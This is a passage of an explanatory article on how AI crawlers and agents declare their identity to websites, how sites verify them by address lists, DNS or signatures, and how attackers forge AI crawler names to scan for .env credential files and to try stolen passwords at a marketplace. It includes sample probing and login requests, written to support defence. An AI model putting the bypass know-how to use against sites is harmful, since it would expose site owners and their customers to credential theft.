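# Self-declared identity of AI agents on the web, and how it is spoofed

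## How AI agents tell a website who they are

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by using a language model to open web pages or act on them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and other companies (the providers) run agents alongside older programs called crawlers, which copy pages in bulk for search engines and AI training. When an agent or crawler requests a page, it usually sends a name, which the site's owner may use to decide whether to let it in. The sender chooses this name, so anyone can send one that belongs to someone else, which is called spoofing. The names of AI companies' programs have become attractive to spoof because many site owners now want those programs to visit.

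### The request and its User-Agent string

A program gets a web page by sending a short text message to the server that holds it. Here is a minimal one, adapted from the example in IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard that defines the format (the IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, writes many of the internet's technical standards):

```
GET /hello.txt HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
User-Agent: curl/7.64.1
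Accept-Language: en, mi
```

The top line requests the file hello.txt and gives the protocol version. The Host line identifies the website, since one server may host many. The User-Agent line identifies the sending software, here version 7.64.1 of curl, a command-line tool for fetching pages. The last line lists the sender's preferred languages, English and Māori. Apart from this message, the server receives little more than the network address the request came from.

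The text after "User-Agent:" is the User-Agent string. Browsers send longer ones, and they are odd to read. Chrome's begins with "Mozilla/5.0" and ends with "Safari", although Chrome is neither. As Mozilla's *User-Agent* reference page explains, almost every browser sends "Mozilla/5.0" for historical reasons, and Chrome adds the rest for compatibility. So browser makers were borrowing each other's names long before AI companies arrived. The string that OpenAI gives for its training crawler has the same clutter, with the useful word near the end:

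```
Mozilla/5.0 AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko); compatible; GPTBot/1.4; ...
```

Changing the user agent string takes one command-line option. *User agent strings to HTTP signatures*, a tutorial from Arcjet, which sells bot detection to developers, shows the reader how to make curl send "hello" as its user agent. If the reader entered OpenAI's string instead, the server's log would show a visit from GPTBot.

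### Names in robots.txt

Site owners also use these names to give instructions. They put a file called robots.txt at the top level of the site and write in it which named programs may fetch which pages. Martijn Koster devised the scheme in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, later turned it into a formal standard. A short file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
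Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Each crawler looks for the group of rules with its name, ignoring capitalization. GPTBot should fetch nothing, because its group disallows the whole site. OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler, may fetch everything, including drafts, because the asterisk group applies only to crawlers not named in any other group. The standard recommends that a crawler include the name it looks for in its User-Agent string, so that site owners can match their rules to their logs.

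Robots.txt works only if the crawler downloads the file, finds the group of rules that applies to it and follows them. A program using a false name can skip the file. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they recommend other tools, such as passwords, for access control.

A newer kind of instruction doesn't name individual crawlers. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has been phasing in support for one such instruction, a general "no AI training" signal based on a draft from an IETF working group. A robots.txt rule that names Anthropic's training crawler still takes priority over this signal.

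### Crawlers, fetchers and agents in a browser

The names stand for programs that do different jobs, so blocking each has a different effect. A training crawler collects pages that may go into the data for a future model. A search crawler collects them so that an AI product can find and cite them. A site owner who blocks GPTBot tells OpenAI not to train on the site's content. Blocking OAI-SearchBot keeps the site out of ChatGPT's search answers, except as a plain navigational link. If a site allows both crawlers, OpenAI may crawl it once and use the pages for both training and search.

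A user-triggered fetcher, such as ChatGPT-User or Claude-User, opens a page because someone has just asked a question that calls for it, whereas both kinds of crawler collect pages with no user waiting. Providers differ on whether user-triggered fetchers must follow robots.txt.

Some agents drive a full browser, where they click, type, log in and buy. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise such agents, notes that they are much harder to tell from human visitors than older bots because they use real browsers and do things people normally do. Some run on the provider's machines and others on the user's own. When the fraud-detection company Castle tested four of them in 2025, only OpenAI's identified itself. Browserbase and Skyvern, which run in the cloud, did not, and neither did Perplexity's Comet, a browser that the user installs. Castle attributes this to commercial incentives, since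 websites can easily block agents that are easy to identify.

The table lists the main names. Those for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google come from the companies' own documentation, except that the entry for ChatGPT agent is based on server logs that Arcjet published in 2025, and the one for Google-Extended on Siteline, a guide to AI crawlers. Perplexity's row comes entirely from second-hand sources, namely Cloudflare's *Bot reference*, Castle's tests, and Centinel Analytica's *PerplexityBot* page. Cloudflare is an intermediary, a company that stands in front of websites and filters their traffic.

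| Provider | Training | Search | Fetching for a user | Driving a browser | Published for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | ChatGPT agent, under an ordinary Chrome string | An address file for each named bot; signatures for ChatGPT agent |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Claude-Agent | An address list for its crawlers |
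| Google | Google-Extended, a name used in robots.txt | Googlebot | Google-NotebookLM and others | Google-Agent | Address files by type of client; host names for a DNS check |
| Perplexity | None listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | Comet, with no name of its own | Address lists for its two named bots |

OpenAI also has OAI-AdsBot, which checks pages that advertisers submit to ChatGPT. Google-Agent is among the newest names. Google added it on 20 March 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and gave it its own address file. How these bots are categorized is open to argument. Castle counts PerplexityBot as a training scraper, whereas Cloudflare and Centinel Analytica class it as search. The user-agent string can't settle the disagreement because it contains a name but no binding statement of purpose.

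### Three claims in one label

The entry "ChatGPT-User/1.0" in a site's log suggests that OpenAI's page-fetching program sent the request, that OpenAI runs that program, and that a person using ChatGPT wanted the page. Any of these claims about the software, the provider and the person can be false while the others are true.

Google documents a case in which a company hosts its website on Google's cloud service and offers visitors a feature that pulls in an outside news feed. When a visitor uses the feature, the request comes from a Google address, even though the company built the feature and its visitor asked for the feed. The feed's owner could easily conclude that Google was crawling it, although no one has lied.

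Comet is a browser with an AI assistant in a sidebar. The user can hand control to the assistant and take it back in the middle of a session, and the User-Agent string doesn't change. Even a shop that knew a visitor was using Comet would not know whether the person or the assistant had pressed a button.

Site operators often care most about who is behind a request. A customer can log in, see past orders and spend money, and an agent acting for that customer needs the same access. It is claiming delegated status, but neither its name nor its network address is evidence that the customer authorized it. Castle notes that even a request from OpenAI's agent, the only one it could authenticate, might come from someone automating an honest purchase or from someone using the agent to guess passwords.

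### Checking the address

A site can check an agent's provider with ordinary tools. The sender writes the User-Agent string but has much less freedom over the network address, because the server sends its replies there. A web connection opens only after both sides have exchanged messages, so a sender who gives a false return address never receives the reply it needs to continue. A name is only a declared identity until the site confirms it by address or signature, which makes it a verified identity.

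The simplest check compares the sender's IP address with a list of address blocks that the provider publishes. Arcjet illustrates the check for OpenAI's search crawler with the block 20.42.10.176/28. An address of this type has 32 binary digits, written as four decimal numbers that each stand for eight of those digits. The "/28" means that the first 28 digits are fixed and the last four can vary, so the block holds 2⁴ = 16 addresses. The first three numbers account for 24 of the fixed digits, and the other four are the first half of 176, which is 1011 0000 in binary. The last number can therefore run from 176 to 191 (1011 1111).

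If a visitor calling itself OAI-SearchBot connects from 20.42.10.183, its address is in the block because 183 in binary is 1011 0111, which starts with the required 1011. The address 20.42.10.1 is outside the block even though its first three numbers match, because 1 in binary is 0000 0001.

The other check uses the Domain Name System, or DNS, the directory that links internet names to numeric addresses. Google recommends it for one-off checks, and it goes in both directions:

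1. The log shows a visitor calling itself Googlebot, from the address 66.249.66.1.
2. The site owner asks DNS which name belongs to that address. The answer is crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com.
3. The owner confirms that the name ends in a domain that Google uses for this purpose, here googlebot.com.
4. The owner asks DNS which address belongs to that name. The answer is 66.249.66.1, the address in the log.

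The last step, looking up the address for the returned name, is needed because whoever controls a block of addresses also controls the names that DNS returns for them. A forger with such control could make its server's address resolve to a name ending in googlebot.com. But only Google can edit the entries under googlebot.com, so the forger cannot make that name point back to its server. Arcjet likes this method because the site has no list to keep up to date. However, it works only where the provider has announced which names to expect, and OpenAI and Anthropic list addresses on their crawler pages instead.

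### Where the address check breaks down

One weakness is that many parties share the same cloud addresses. Google's instructions accept names ending in googleusercontent.com, a domain that also covers the feed-fetching feature described above, so an owner who wants to admit only Googlebot must accept only names ending in googlebot.com. Google also lists its crawlers' addresses in separate files from its general list, and the two can be confused. Harrison, a network specialist who writes for the site TrustMyIP, describes someone who checked visitors against the general list and for two months admitted anything running on Google Cloud. This is a single anecdote, but the way Google organizes the files makes the mistake plausible.

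Bots from the same company can also share addresses. TrustMyIP reports that OpenAI's files for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot have several address blocks in common. An address in those blocks shows that a request came from OpenAI, but not which bot sent it, so a firewall rule that blocks those addresses to stop the training crawler also stops the search crawler.

Address lists also lag behind the bots. When Search Engine Journal reported on OAI-AdsBot, OpenAI had documented the bot but had not published its addresses. OpenAI's page now links to a file of them. Advice about the lists also goes out of date. Radware's *The AI Identity Dilemma* (2025), an advisory from a company that sells bot filtering, called Anthropic "the weakest link" because it published no official address ranges, and Castle also reported that there were none. Anthropic now publishes a list and states that a crawler whose address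 is on it comes from Anthropic. A security team still relying on the advisory would think it had no way to confirm that a ClaudeBot visit was genuine.

Some agents declare names that websites cannot verify. *What is Claude-Web?*, an entry in Known Agents' directory of bots, describes a name attributed to Anthropic that has no official documentation and no published means of verification. Still, 19% of the leading websites that the directory tracks had robots.txt rules for that name in November 2026.

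The method works least well for agents in full browsers. Comet runs on the user's computer and connects from the user's address, which would not be on any list Perplexity could publish. Hosted agents can be just as hard to identify. When Arcjet sent ChatGPT's agent to Arcjet's website, the request came from a Cloudflare address in Britain, where the user was, with a standard Chrome string. The agent's name and address made it look like an unknown visitor from a hosting company. The programmer Simon Willison saw a similar string and suspected OpenAI of hiding the agent, but then noticed a separate header naming chatgpt.com, which was part of a cryptographic signature on the request.

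### When a name is worth forging

An agent's name becomes worth spoofing once site owners grant access to programs that use it, and providers ask them to do so. In its guidance, OpenAI tells advertisers to work with their security teams so that robots.txt and the site's bot filters allow its crawlers. Its crawler documentation pairs this request with the crawlers' published addresses, but an owner in a hurry can allow the name without checking the addresses.

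Spoofing is a greater risk with AI agents because they need to do more than read pages. According to Radware, bot filters traditionally trusted a "good" bot based on its name, its address and its use of only GET requests, which fetch pages. Booking a hotel or logging in takes a POST request, which sends data to the site. Site owners who want business from AI agents therefore have to let some automated visitors submit forms, so a forged name that once only let a bot read pages may now let it reach the login page. Radware adds that an attacker need only copy the string ChatGPT uses to identify itself and route the traffic through home internet connections. That would work on a site that checks only the name, but a site that also compares the address with OpenAI's file would reject the request.

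A small inequality, offered purely as an illustration, puts the incentive in order. Let q be the chance that the site checks a request, and suppose that a check always exposes a forgery. Let B be the forger's gain from getting in, L the loss from being caught, and c the cost of forging. Forging pays when

(1 − q)B > qL + c

which is the same as q < (B − c)/(B + L). Take B = 10, L = 1 and c = 0. Forging then pays until q passes 10/11, or about 91%. A site that checks nine requests out of ten is still worth attacking: the forger expects to gain 1 and to lose 0.9.

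The numbers are invented, but they point in a realistic direction. c is close to zero because the forgery is a line of text. L is small for an anonymous sender, who loses one request and perhaps the use of one address. If L is zero, forging is worthwhile at any rate of checking below 100%. The site does control B, the gain from using the name. If B is only 1 and L is still 1, the threshold falls to one half. Every privilege that an owner attaches to a name raises the threshold again.

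A website can automatically compare every request with a published list, which brings q close to 1 for a name like GPTBot. If a name has no published list, q is zero, however careful the website's owner is. Forgers can choose which name to use, and Radware expects them to pick the provider whose identity is hardest to confirm.

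## Credential scanners that used the names of AI crawlers

In August 2026 the security company GreyNoise, which records internet traffic with its own sensors, reported that automated scanners were using the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies while looking for passwords and cloud keys. At least six of these names were easy to confirm, because their companies publish the crawlers' addresses. Radware had expected forgers to pick the names that are hardest to confirm, but the scanners' operators apparently expected most sites not to check.

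### The requests

The scanners' main target was a file called .env, in which an application keeps database passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets. It belongs outside the folder that the web server publishes. If a developer leaves it inside that folder, anyone who asks for it may get it:

```
GET /.env HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 ... compatible; ClaudeBot/1.0; ...
```

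The scanners also tried variants such as /app/.env and /.env.bak (a likely name for a backup copy), as well as /.aws/credentials, where Amazon's tools store cloud keys. Their full ClaudeBot User-Agent string was identical to Anthropic's, so no rule based on that string could distinguish the scanners from Anthropic's crawler.

Between 28 July and 23 August, the same 824 addresses sent requests under six of the 13 names, belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, in almost equal numbers for each name. The matching totals suggest a program that cycles through a list of names, since four companies' crawlers, each working through its own list of pages, would be unlikely to produce them.

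Requests under all six names also had the same client fingerprint, a short code computed from the way a program builds its requests. GreyNoise published part of the fingerprint, ge11nn05enus, which stands for a GET request over HTTP 1.1 with no cookie, no referring page, five headers and a preference for American English. Anthropic's real crawler sends eight headers and no language preference. A fingerprint identifies software that many people can run on many machines, so the match doesn't show that a single operator was responsible. Over 90 days, requests with this fingerprint used more than 1,500 different User-Agent strings, mostly those of ordinary browsers.

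Google-Extended, one of the names used with this fingerprint, is false from any address because it exists only for use in robots.txt and no Google crawler sends it. GreyNoise counted 263,849 sessions that used it. The operators may have copied a list of AI names without checking what each was for. They also used two Amazon names, in even greater volume, with strings that differ from the ones Amazon documents.

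### How GreyNoise established the forgery

GreyNoise compared every address that had sent a forged name with the address lists published by the four companies and Amazon, and found no matches. This would be weak evidence of forgery if the real crawlers had also stopped using their published addresses. GreyNoise could rule that out for ClaudeBot, because thousands of sessions with that name came from Anthropic's published block of 1,024 addresses, 216.73.216.0/22, in the same weeks.

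The scanners' behavior also suggested that they were not real AI crawlers. Anthropic's real crawler requested robots.txt more often than any other file, in 12% of its traffic, and never asked for a credential file. The sensors received no requests for robots.txt under the six forged names. The lack of robots.txt requests is weak evidence on its own. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), a study of bot visits to one institution's websites, found that 15 of 47 bots never fetched the file while it barred most bots from the whole site. GreyNoise advises judging a crawler over several days, because real ones keep a copy of the file. The requests for credential files are much stronger evidence, because a crawler has no use for passwords in training a model or answering a question.

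Blocking the scanners by network would not have worked. The 824 addresses lay in 795 separate networks of 256 addresses each, so blocking those networks would have shut out 203,520 addresses, about 247 for every one the scanners used. GreyNoise published the 824 addresses, so a site could block them individually, but the operators can move to new ones. The providers' lists are more useful here because a site can use them to recognize the real crawlers even after the operators move.

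GreyNoise saw only the requests. It did not establish that any server had returned a file or name an operator. PPC Land notes that the report's headline mentions DeepSeek, but the text never lists all eight companies.

### What follows a successful theft

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), a security researcher who posts as hrbrmstr describes a smaller experiment with honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract attackers. These servers did return their .env files, which held fake Amazon cloud keys that raised an alarm when anyone used them.

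Over six days from 29 August, machines on Google's cloud took about fifty sets of keys. In each run they cycled through between 43 and 473 User-Agent strings, including those of GPTBot, ClaudeBot and xAI's GrokBot. Twice, the thief tried a key on the cheapest text model in Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of stealing it. The calls failed because the keys carried no permissions. With real keys, the owner would have started paying for someone else's AI use before most monitoring systems detected the theft.

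Nothing published links these machines to the scanners that GreyNoise saw, but both relied on site operators not checking a crawler's declared identity. As hrbrmstr notes, a single DNS lookup would have exposed the false GrokBot, because its address belonged to Google's cloud.

### How common false names are

Other companies reported similar scans in the same months. Known Agents, which also monitors traffic, saw several forged names become much more common in early August, according to the Russian news report *Выдает себя за ChatGPT, а сам ищет пароли на вашем сайте* (Antipov, 2026). That fits GreyNoise's finding that nearly all of its traffic under the six names arrived in August. The bots that Known Agents saw also looked for the settings files of AI coding tools, such as /.claude.json, which can hold keys to paid AI services. Googlebot was still the most commonly forged name. Requests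 falsely using it made up about 0.5% of all the traffic Known Agents observed, compared with roughly 0.1% each for ChatGPT-User, GPTBot and ClaudeBot.

In October, Fastly reported in *AI Bot Cosplay* that in a single day it had recorded over 6 million requests that probed for private files under AI names. Fastly is an intermediary that sells rules for blocking such impostors. Later that month, Ahmed's *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (2026) described a scanner that used 32 AI names. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* attributes the same number of names to one actor.

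HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) estimates what share of the traffic under AI names is false, which these counts don't show. The company, which sells bot filtering, examined two weeks of traffic to its customers' websites in July 2025 under the names of 16 AI crawlers and fetchers. It counted a request as verified if it came from the network addresses that the provider documents, and as spoofed otherwise. By this measure, 5.7% of the requests were spoofed, or more than 2 million a day. The table shows the rates for four of the most forged names.

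| Name | Share of requests that were false | Verified requests for each false one |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | about 16.5% | 5 |
| MistralAI-User | 2.6% | 37 |
| GPTBot | 1.5% | 66 |
| Perplexity-User | 1.1% | 88 |

ChatGPT-User alone accounted for about 2 million false requests a day, nearly the whole total. The 5.7% average therefore combines one heavily forged name with fifteen others that had far fewer false requests. Three of the four names in the table belong to user-triggered fetchers. HUMAN hypothesizes that forgers prefer these names because site owners welcome the visibility the fetchers bring, and because forged requests blend in easily with the fetchers' irregular visits.

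Most of the forgers in this study seem to have wanted content. One luxury property listing drew more than 54,000 spoofed requests on a single site, and HUMAN suspects that rival estate agencies were watching the market.

It is less certain that all 2 million requests were forged. Nearly all of those that used the name ChatGPT-User came from the Microsoft cloud network that also hosts the real fetcher, and some came from addresses just outside OpenAI's published blocks. One busy address was 40.84.221.0, while the nearest blocks that HUMAN cites begin at 40.84.221.208. HUMAN sees this as camouflage to fool sites that check only which network a request comes from. But a genuine fetcher on a machine that OpenAI had not yet listed would look the same. The three neighboring addresses that HUMAN gives as examples all end in 0, which some logging systems write in place of the last number to protect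 privacy. HUMAN doesn't discuss whether its logs did this.

The daily counts support HUMAN's reading. False requests stayed close to 2 million a day while verified ones varied between roughly 9 and 12 million, and requests from OpenAI's unlisted machines would probably have risen and fallen with real use. Even so, 5.7% is best treated as an upper estimate.

DataDome's *agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far* (2026) gives 7.9 million false ChatGPT-User requests for February 2026, about 280,000 a day. PerplexityBot had the highest false share in DataDome's data, at nearly 2.4%, so the share for ChatGPT-User must have been below that, compared with 16.5% in the earlier count. The two companies protect different websites and may apply different tests, so the difference does not show that forgery declined.

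All of these vendors sell defenses against bots or data about attacks, and they benefit if the problem looks large. GreyNoise's finding is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare its 824 addresses with the providers' lists.

### What the name buys

Anyone can read a .env file on a badly configured server, whatever name they give. A forged name helps only if something in front of the server would otherwise stop the request. Many sites have a firewall that blocks suspected scanners or limits how many requests a visitor can make. If the owner has exempted OpenAI's names from those controls across the whole site, the exemption also covers /.env. If the limit applies to each User-Agent string separately, a scanner can also make more requests by changing names, because each name has its own limit.

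Few sites seem to detect the forgery. DataDome's *ai agent identity crisis* reports that the company sent requests with a false ChatGPT-User string to 698,214 websites and found about 80% of them unprotected. A site that lets everyone in would also count as unprotected, so the test doesn't measure how often sites let a request in because of the name.

Using an AI crawler's name also hides a scanner in the logs. In GreyNoise's data, almost every forged session carried the same "Web Crawler" label as genuine crawler traffic. An analyst who filters out crawlers to look for attacks would remove these attacks too.

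### A thousand requests

Suppose a website receives 1,000 requests under the names of AI crawlers, and 57 are false (the share HUMAN found) while 943 are genuine. The table compares a rule that admits any request with one of these names to one that checks the request's address against a list, for lists of different ages.

| Rule | Genuine admitted | Genuine refused | False admitted | False refused |
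|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow by name | 943 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| Address check, current list | 943 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| Address check, list slightly out of date | 924 | 19 | 0 | 57 |

In the last row, the providers have added machines since the site downloaded their lists, and 2% of genuine requests come from addresses missing from its copy. The check still refuses every false request, but a quarter of the 76 requests it refuses are genuine. An owner who counted every refusal as a forgery would report a rate of 7.6% instead of 5.7%. If more than about 6% of genuine requests (57/943) come from missing addresses, the check refuses more genuine requests than false ones.

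Lists can fall much further behind than that. PPC Land reports that Apple added 4,656 addresses for its crawler in one unannounced update in August 2026, and that any earlier copy lacked two thirds of the new total. If genuine requests came evenly from all the addresses, a site with the old copy would refuse 629 of the 943. Google has refreshed its files daily since March 2025, but this helps only the sites that download them again. An old list can also let a forger pass the check, if a provider gives up a cloud address and the forger rents it.

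An owner can limit the damage from an old list by treating a request that fails the check like one from any unknown visitor, instead of blocking it. Owners can also defend against credential scanners without a list. GreyNoise advises them to keep secret files out of the published folder and to raise an alarm at any request for /.env, whatever name the visitor gives.

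## A login attack carried out under an AI agent's name

In October 2026, attackers using the name of a popular consumer AI agent tried stolen passwords at an online marketplace. The marketplace received 414,210 of these visits in one week. All went to the sign-in page and ended in errors.

Pogorelec (2026) reported the case in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, using figures from Cequence, which sells defenses against bots. Pogorelec did not name the marketplace or the agent. Cequence's website advertises a joint report with the consultancy KPMG on login bots that pose as legitimate agents, and the figures probably come from that report.

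### Trying stolen passwords in bulk

This kind of attack is called credential stuffing. Attackers take usernames and passwords stolen from one company and use software to try each pair at another. Akamai's *What Is Credential Stuffing?* explains that this works because many people reuse their passwords. The attackers can then take over the accounts they get into or sell the working pairs to other criminals.

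The marketplace received about 41 of these visits a minute. Any one of them would have looked like a customer mistyping a password, so someone had to look at many visits together to see the attack.

Every visit failed, which is odd. If each visit tried one pair and one pair in a thousand had worked, the attackers would have opened about 414 accounts. Either almost none of the pairs on the list were valid, or something other than wrong passwords caused the errors, such as a filter that refused every request or a fault in the attackers' software. Pogorelec doesn't report which, or whether the marketplace treated visits under the agent's name differently. If every attempt did fail, the attackers gained nothing from the false name.

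The published evidence of forgery is the visitors' behavior. A real agent working for many customers would open other pages and sometimes sign in successfully. Behavior alone doesn't rule out that the attackers were using the real agent, but running a language model for each of 414,210 guesses would be an expensive way to test passwords.

### From reading to acting

A site that admits crawlers by name can still keep forgers out of its accounts by accepting only GET requests from them, because signing in usually takes a POST request. Here is an invented POST request from an invented agent, ShopHelper:

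```
POST /login HTTP/1.1
Host: market.example
User-Agent: ShopHelper/1.0
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

email=ana%40mail.example&password=tulip1987
```

The last line holds what Ana, the customer, would type into the sign-in form (%40 stands for the @ sign). An attacker who had Ana's password could send the same request. A GET-only rule blocks this request whoever sends it, but a marketplace that wants orders from ShopHelper's users has to lift the rule for ShopHelper. If it recognizes ShopHelper only by name, it also lifts the rule for every impostor.

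Radware described this change in November 2025, eleven months before the marketplace attack, and listed online retail among the industries most at risk. According to Radware, OpenAI recommends that sites not limit ChatGPT's agents to GET requests. Businesses also have a commercial reason to comply, since they expect agents to become a major sales channel. Radware adds that real agents now run a page's scripts and use its login forms and checkouts, so their traffic resembles an attacker's more than crawler traffic did. Site owners also expect agent traffic to grow, so a sudden rise under an agent's name may not alarm them.

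Between July and September 2026, more than 65% of the customers of Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, saw AI agents at protected steps such as logins, registrations and checkouts (Lagonsin, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, 2026). In DataDome's data, AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months (Rijo, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, 2026).

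### What share of agent visits is false

Cequence also examined 281,627 agent visits across five industries in mid-October. In 85% of them, the agent read pages or compared products. In about one in seven, or roughly 40,000 visits, it booked, bought, signed in or managed an account. DataDome found a somewhat lower share for Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 8.9% of Muse's sampled requests reached logins, payments, account creation or forms. DataDome's figure counts requests rather than visits, and a single visit can involve many requests.

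Pogorelec puts the false visits at about one and a half times all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. Dividing 414,210 by 281,627 gives 1.47, so the sample may well be that week's count. Pooling the two figures gives

414,210 / (414,210 + 281,627) ≈ 0.595

so about 60% of the combined visits were false. This is not a general rate. The false visits come from one marketplace that was under attack, while the genuine ones come from sites in five industries. The pooled figure leaves out false visits to other sites, and nobody has published how many genuine agents visited the marketplace that week. The table shows how much the result depends on what is included.

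| What the calculation includes | Genuine visits | False visits | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample and the marketplace attack | 281,627 | 414,210 | 60% |
| The same, without visits that only read or compared | about 40,000 | 414,210 | 91% |
| The sample and two attacks of this size | 281,627 | 828,420 | 75% |
| The sample alone, treated as all genuine | 281,627 | 0 | 0% |

Even the zero in the last row is an assumption, because a careful impostor could have passed as a genuine agent in Cequence's sample.

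Calculating a general spoofing rate would require data on genuine and false visits to the same sites over the same period. HUMAN Security's 5.7% rate for crawlers and fetchers in 2025 came from such a study, but it is little guide to agents that log in. The marketplace attack would also look small in a larger count, since DataDome recorded 58.2 million requests from AI-driven browsers in September alone, according to Abu-Fadel.

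Impersonation seems to be widespread. Abu-Fadel also describes a survey by Fingerprint, which sells device identification, in which 79% of 300 leaders at US financial firms reported detecting malicious bots that posed as AI assistants or search crawlers. But that figure doesn't measure how many of these bots each firm detected.

### How agents identify themselves and how sites check

Genuine agents cause some of this confusion. According to DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, 80% of AI agents rely on a User-Agent string to identify themselves. The rest offer a published address list, a DNS check or a signature. DataDome calls all three cryptographic proof, but only the signature is. It attributes the reliance on User-Agent strings partly to agents that run on users' own computers or on shared servers.

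DataDome doesn't say how many agents it examined or how it chose them. It also counts agents rather than visits, which can give a very different result. If eight out of ten agents declared only a name, the figure would be 80% even if the other two made nearly all the visits. Lagonsin reports that Arkose Labs, which counted sessions, found no verified identity in 97.7% of those by legitimate agents. So for most of these sessions, a site couldn't have told honest agents from impostors by demanding proof of identity.

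DataDome sent websites a request with a false ChatGPT-User string, and 79.7% let it through while 17.8% blocked it. Some of the sites that blocked it may have done so without checking its IP address, because they refuse every visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User, including the real fetcher.

How much the name helped depends on how many sites would have admitted the same request under an ordinary browser's name, which DataDome doesn't report. The ChatGPT name would have raised a forger's admission rate by less than one percentage point if that share were 79%, and by about 30 points if it were 50%. A newer DataDome test suggests the smaller effect, because many sites seem to admit almost any automated visitor. Rijo reports that 65.3% of the 21,491 sites tested let in all ten of the company's test bots. However, the two tests used different sets of sites, and DataDome describes no attempt to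 sign in, so the results don't show how well sites protect accounts. A shop can protect its accounts well even if it leaves its public pages open.

DataDome sells the checks it says are missing, and its article ends by inviting readers to scan their own sites. The 80% figure for agents deserves less weight than the site test, because only the site test has a stated sample and a request others could repeat.

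### Judging the session

Pogorelec reports that Cequence advises sites to judge visitors by their behavior. Under this advice, a site should treat a client as abusive, whatever its name, if it opens only the sign-in page and every login attempt fails. The marketplace attack fits this pattern exactly, and a site can apply the rule without help from the agent's provider. Judging behavior can also catch misuse of a genuine service. DataDome says that attackers have used ChatGPT's own infrastructure for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into text a site expects to be harmless.

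The site still has to decide how to group visits. Suppose the real agent had also signed in successfully 1,000 times at the marketplace that week. Of all the visits under its name, 99.8% would have failed, but blocking the name would also have shut out the customers behind those 1,000 sign-ins. Grouping visits by address or client fingerprint could separate the real agent from the impostor, unless the attackers imitated those too.

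The marketplace attackers were also easy to spot because they did nothing except try to sign in. A more careful attacker could browse a few products first and then sign in with a working password. HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of an agent that browses quickly and completes a checkout, which could be a customer's shopping assistant or a fraud operation. Both behave the same way, so a site can't tell them apart by watching the session.

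Cequence therefore recommends extra checks when an agent makes a payment or changes a payee or who controls an account. These include rate limits and step-up verification, in which the site asks for further proof, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. The checks would rarely affect agents that only read or compare. Radware would go further and challenge every automated client at any page that accepts POST requests, including the login page. In Cequence's sample, that policy could affect up to about 40,000 visits, including those in which a customer's agent signed in only to look at an order.

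The type of check matters as much as where it is placed. Radware recommends "AI-resistant" challenges, but an honest agent is also AI, so a puzzle that stops an attacker's software will also stop the customer's agent. Siefker (2026), however, argues in *What the Rest of the Industry Isn't Telling You* that modern AI easily solves such puzzles, in which case they protect nobody. A code sent to the customer's phone avoids this problem because it tests whether the customer is involved. An honest agent can continue once the customer supplies the code, but a thief who has only the password cannot. One genuine agent, which presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser, completed checks of this kind at a telecom carrier. The customer must be available, though, so an agent told to buy tickets overnight may have to wait until morning.

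According to Abu-Fadel, 40% of the financial leaders in Fingerprint's survey said their main fear was losing customers by blocking legitimate assistants.

Siefker, a sales executive at Cequence, reports that the company blocked 3.51 million login attempts in 31 days at a consumer technology brand. About 82% of that traffic scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection, so Cequence relied on behavior. Siefker calls the traffic a coordinated attack, but also writes that it involved "Real end users, real AI assistants". In June, Cequence (2026) described what appears to be the same episode. According to that account, an open-source library let AI assistants and home-automation software log in for legitimate users and collect their data, and eventually sent logins for hundreds of thousands of people from thousands of addresses.

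A company has good reason to limit traffic on that scale. But Siefker's claim that the blocking disrupted no legitimate customers is hard to reconcile with this account of who was using the library. Many of the company's customers had chosen to use the software, even though the company had not approved it.

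## What websites do to clients that declare an AI name

In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*) found that about one popular site in five refuses a client that calls itself an AI agent but admits the same client when it calls itself Chrome. DataDome's test with a false ChatGPT-User string did not show how the same request would have been treated under a browser's name.

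### One client under many names

The PARALLAX system visits each page many times from the same place with the same software, varying the name it gives. The main test used a simple client that fetches pages without running their scripts. It copied Chrome's headers and the way Chrome sets up an encrypted connection.

The researchers compared Chrome with 15 other identities. Eight were AI names, including ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and GPTBot. The others included Googlebot, Bingbot, Firefox, two common automation tools and an unknown research bot whose name wasn't linked to any company. Fourteen of the 15 differed from Chrome only in the User-Agent string. The other one kept Chrome's string but requested the page in Markdown, a plain-text format.

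The client visited each page 18 times within a minute or two. It called itself Chrome on the first and last visits and used the 15 identities in random order in between. It also visited once more as Chrome at a random point, as a null test to measure how often visits differ for reasons other than the name. This can happen because some pages change every few seconds and some servers fail now and then.

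The researchers started with the 10,000 most popular domains, of which 6,648 returned a web page to Chrome. Merging country versions of the same site and dropping sites without a complete set of visits left 4,705. They fetched each site's homepage and up to two inner pages. They counted a site as refusing a name if, on any page, the client received an error, a block page or no answer within 25 seconds under that name, while all three Chrome visits succeeded.

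### Refusals by name

The table gives the share of sites that refused each name from three places. The campus column covers all 4,705 sites, while the other two cover only the homepages of a smaller sample.

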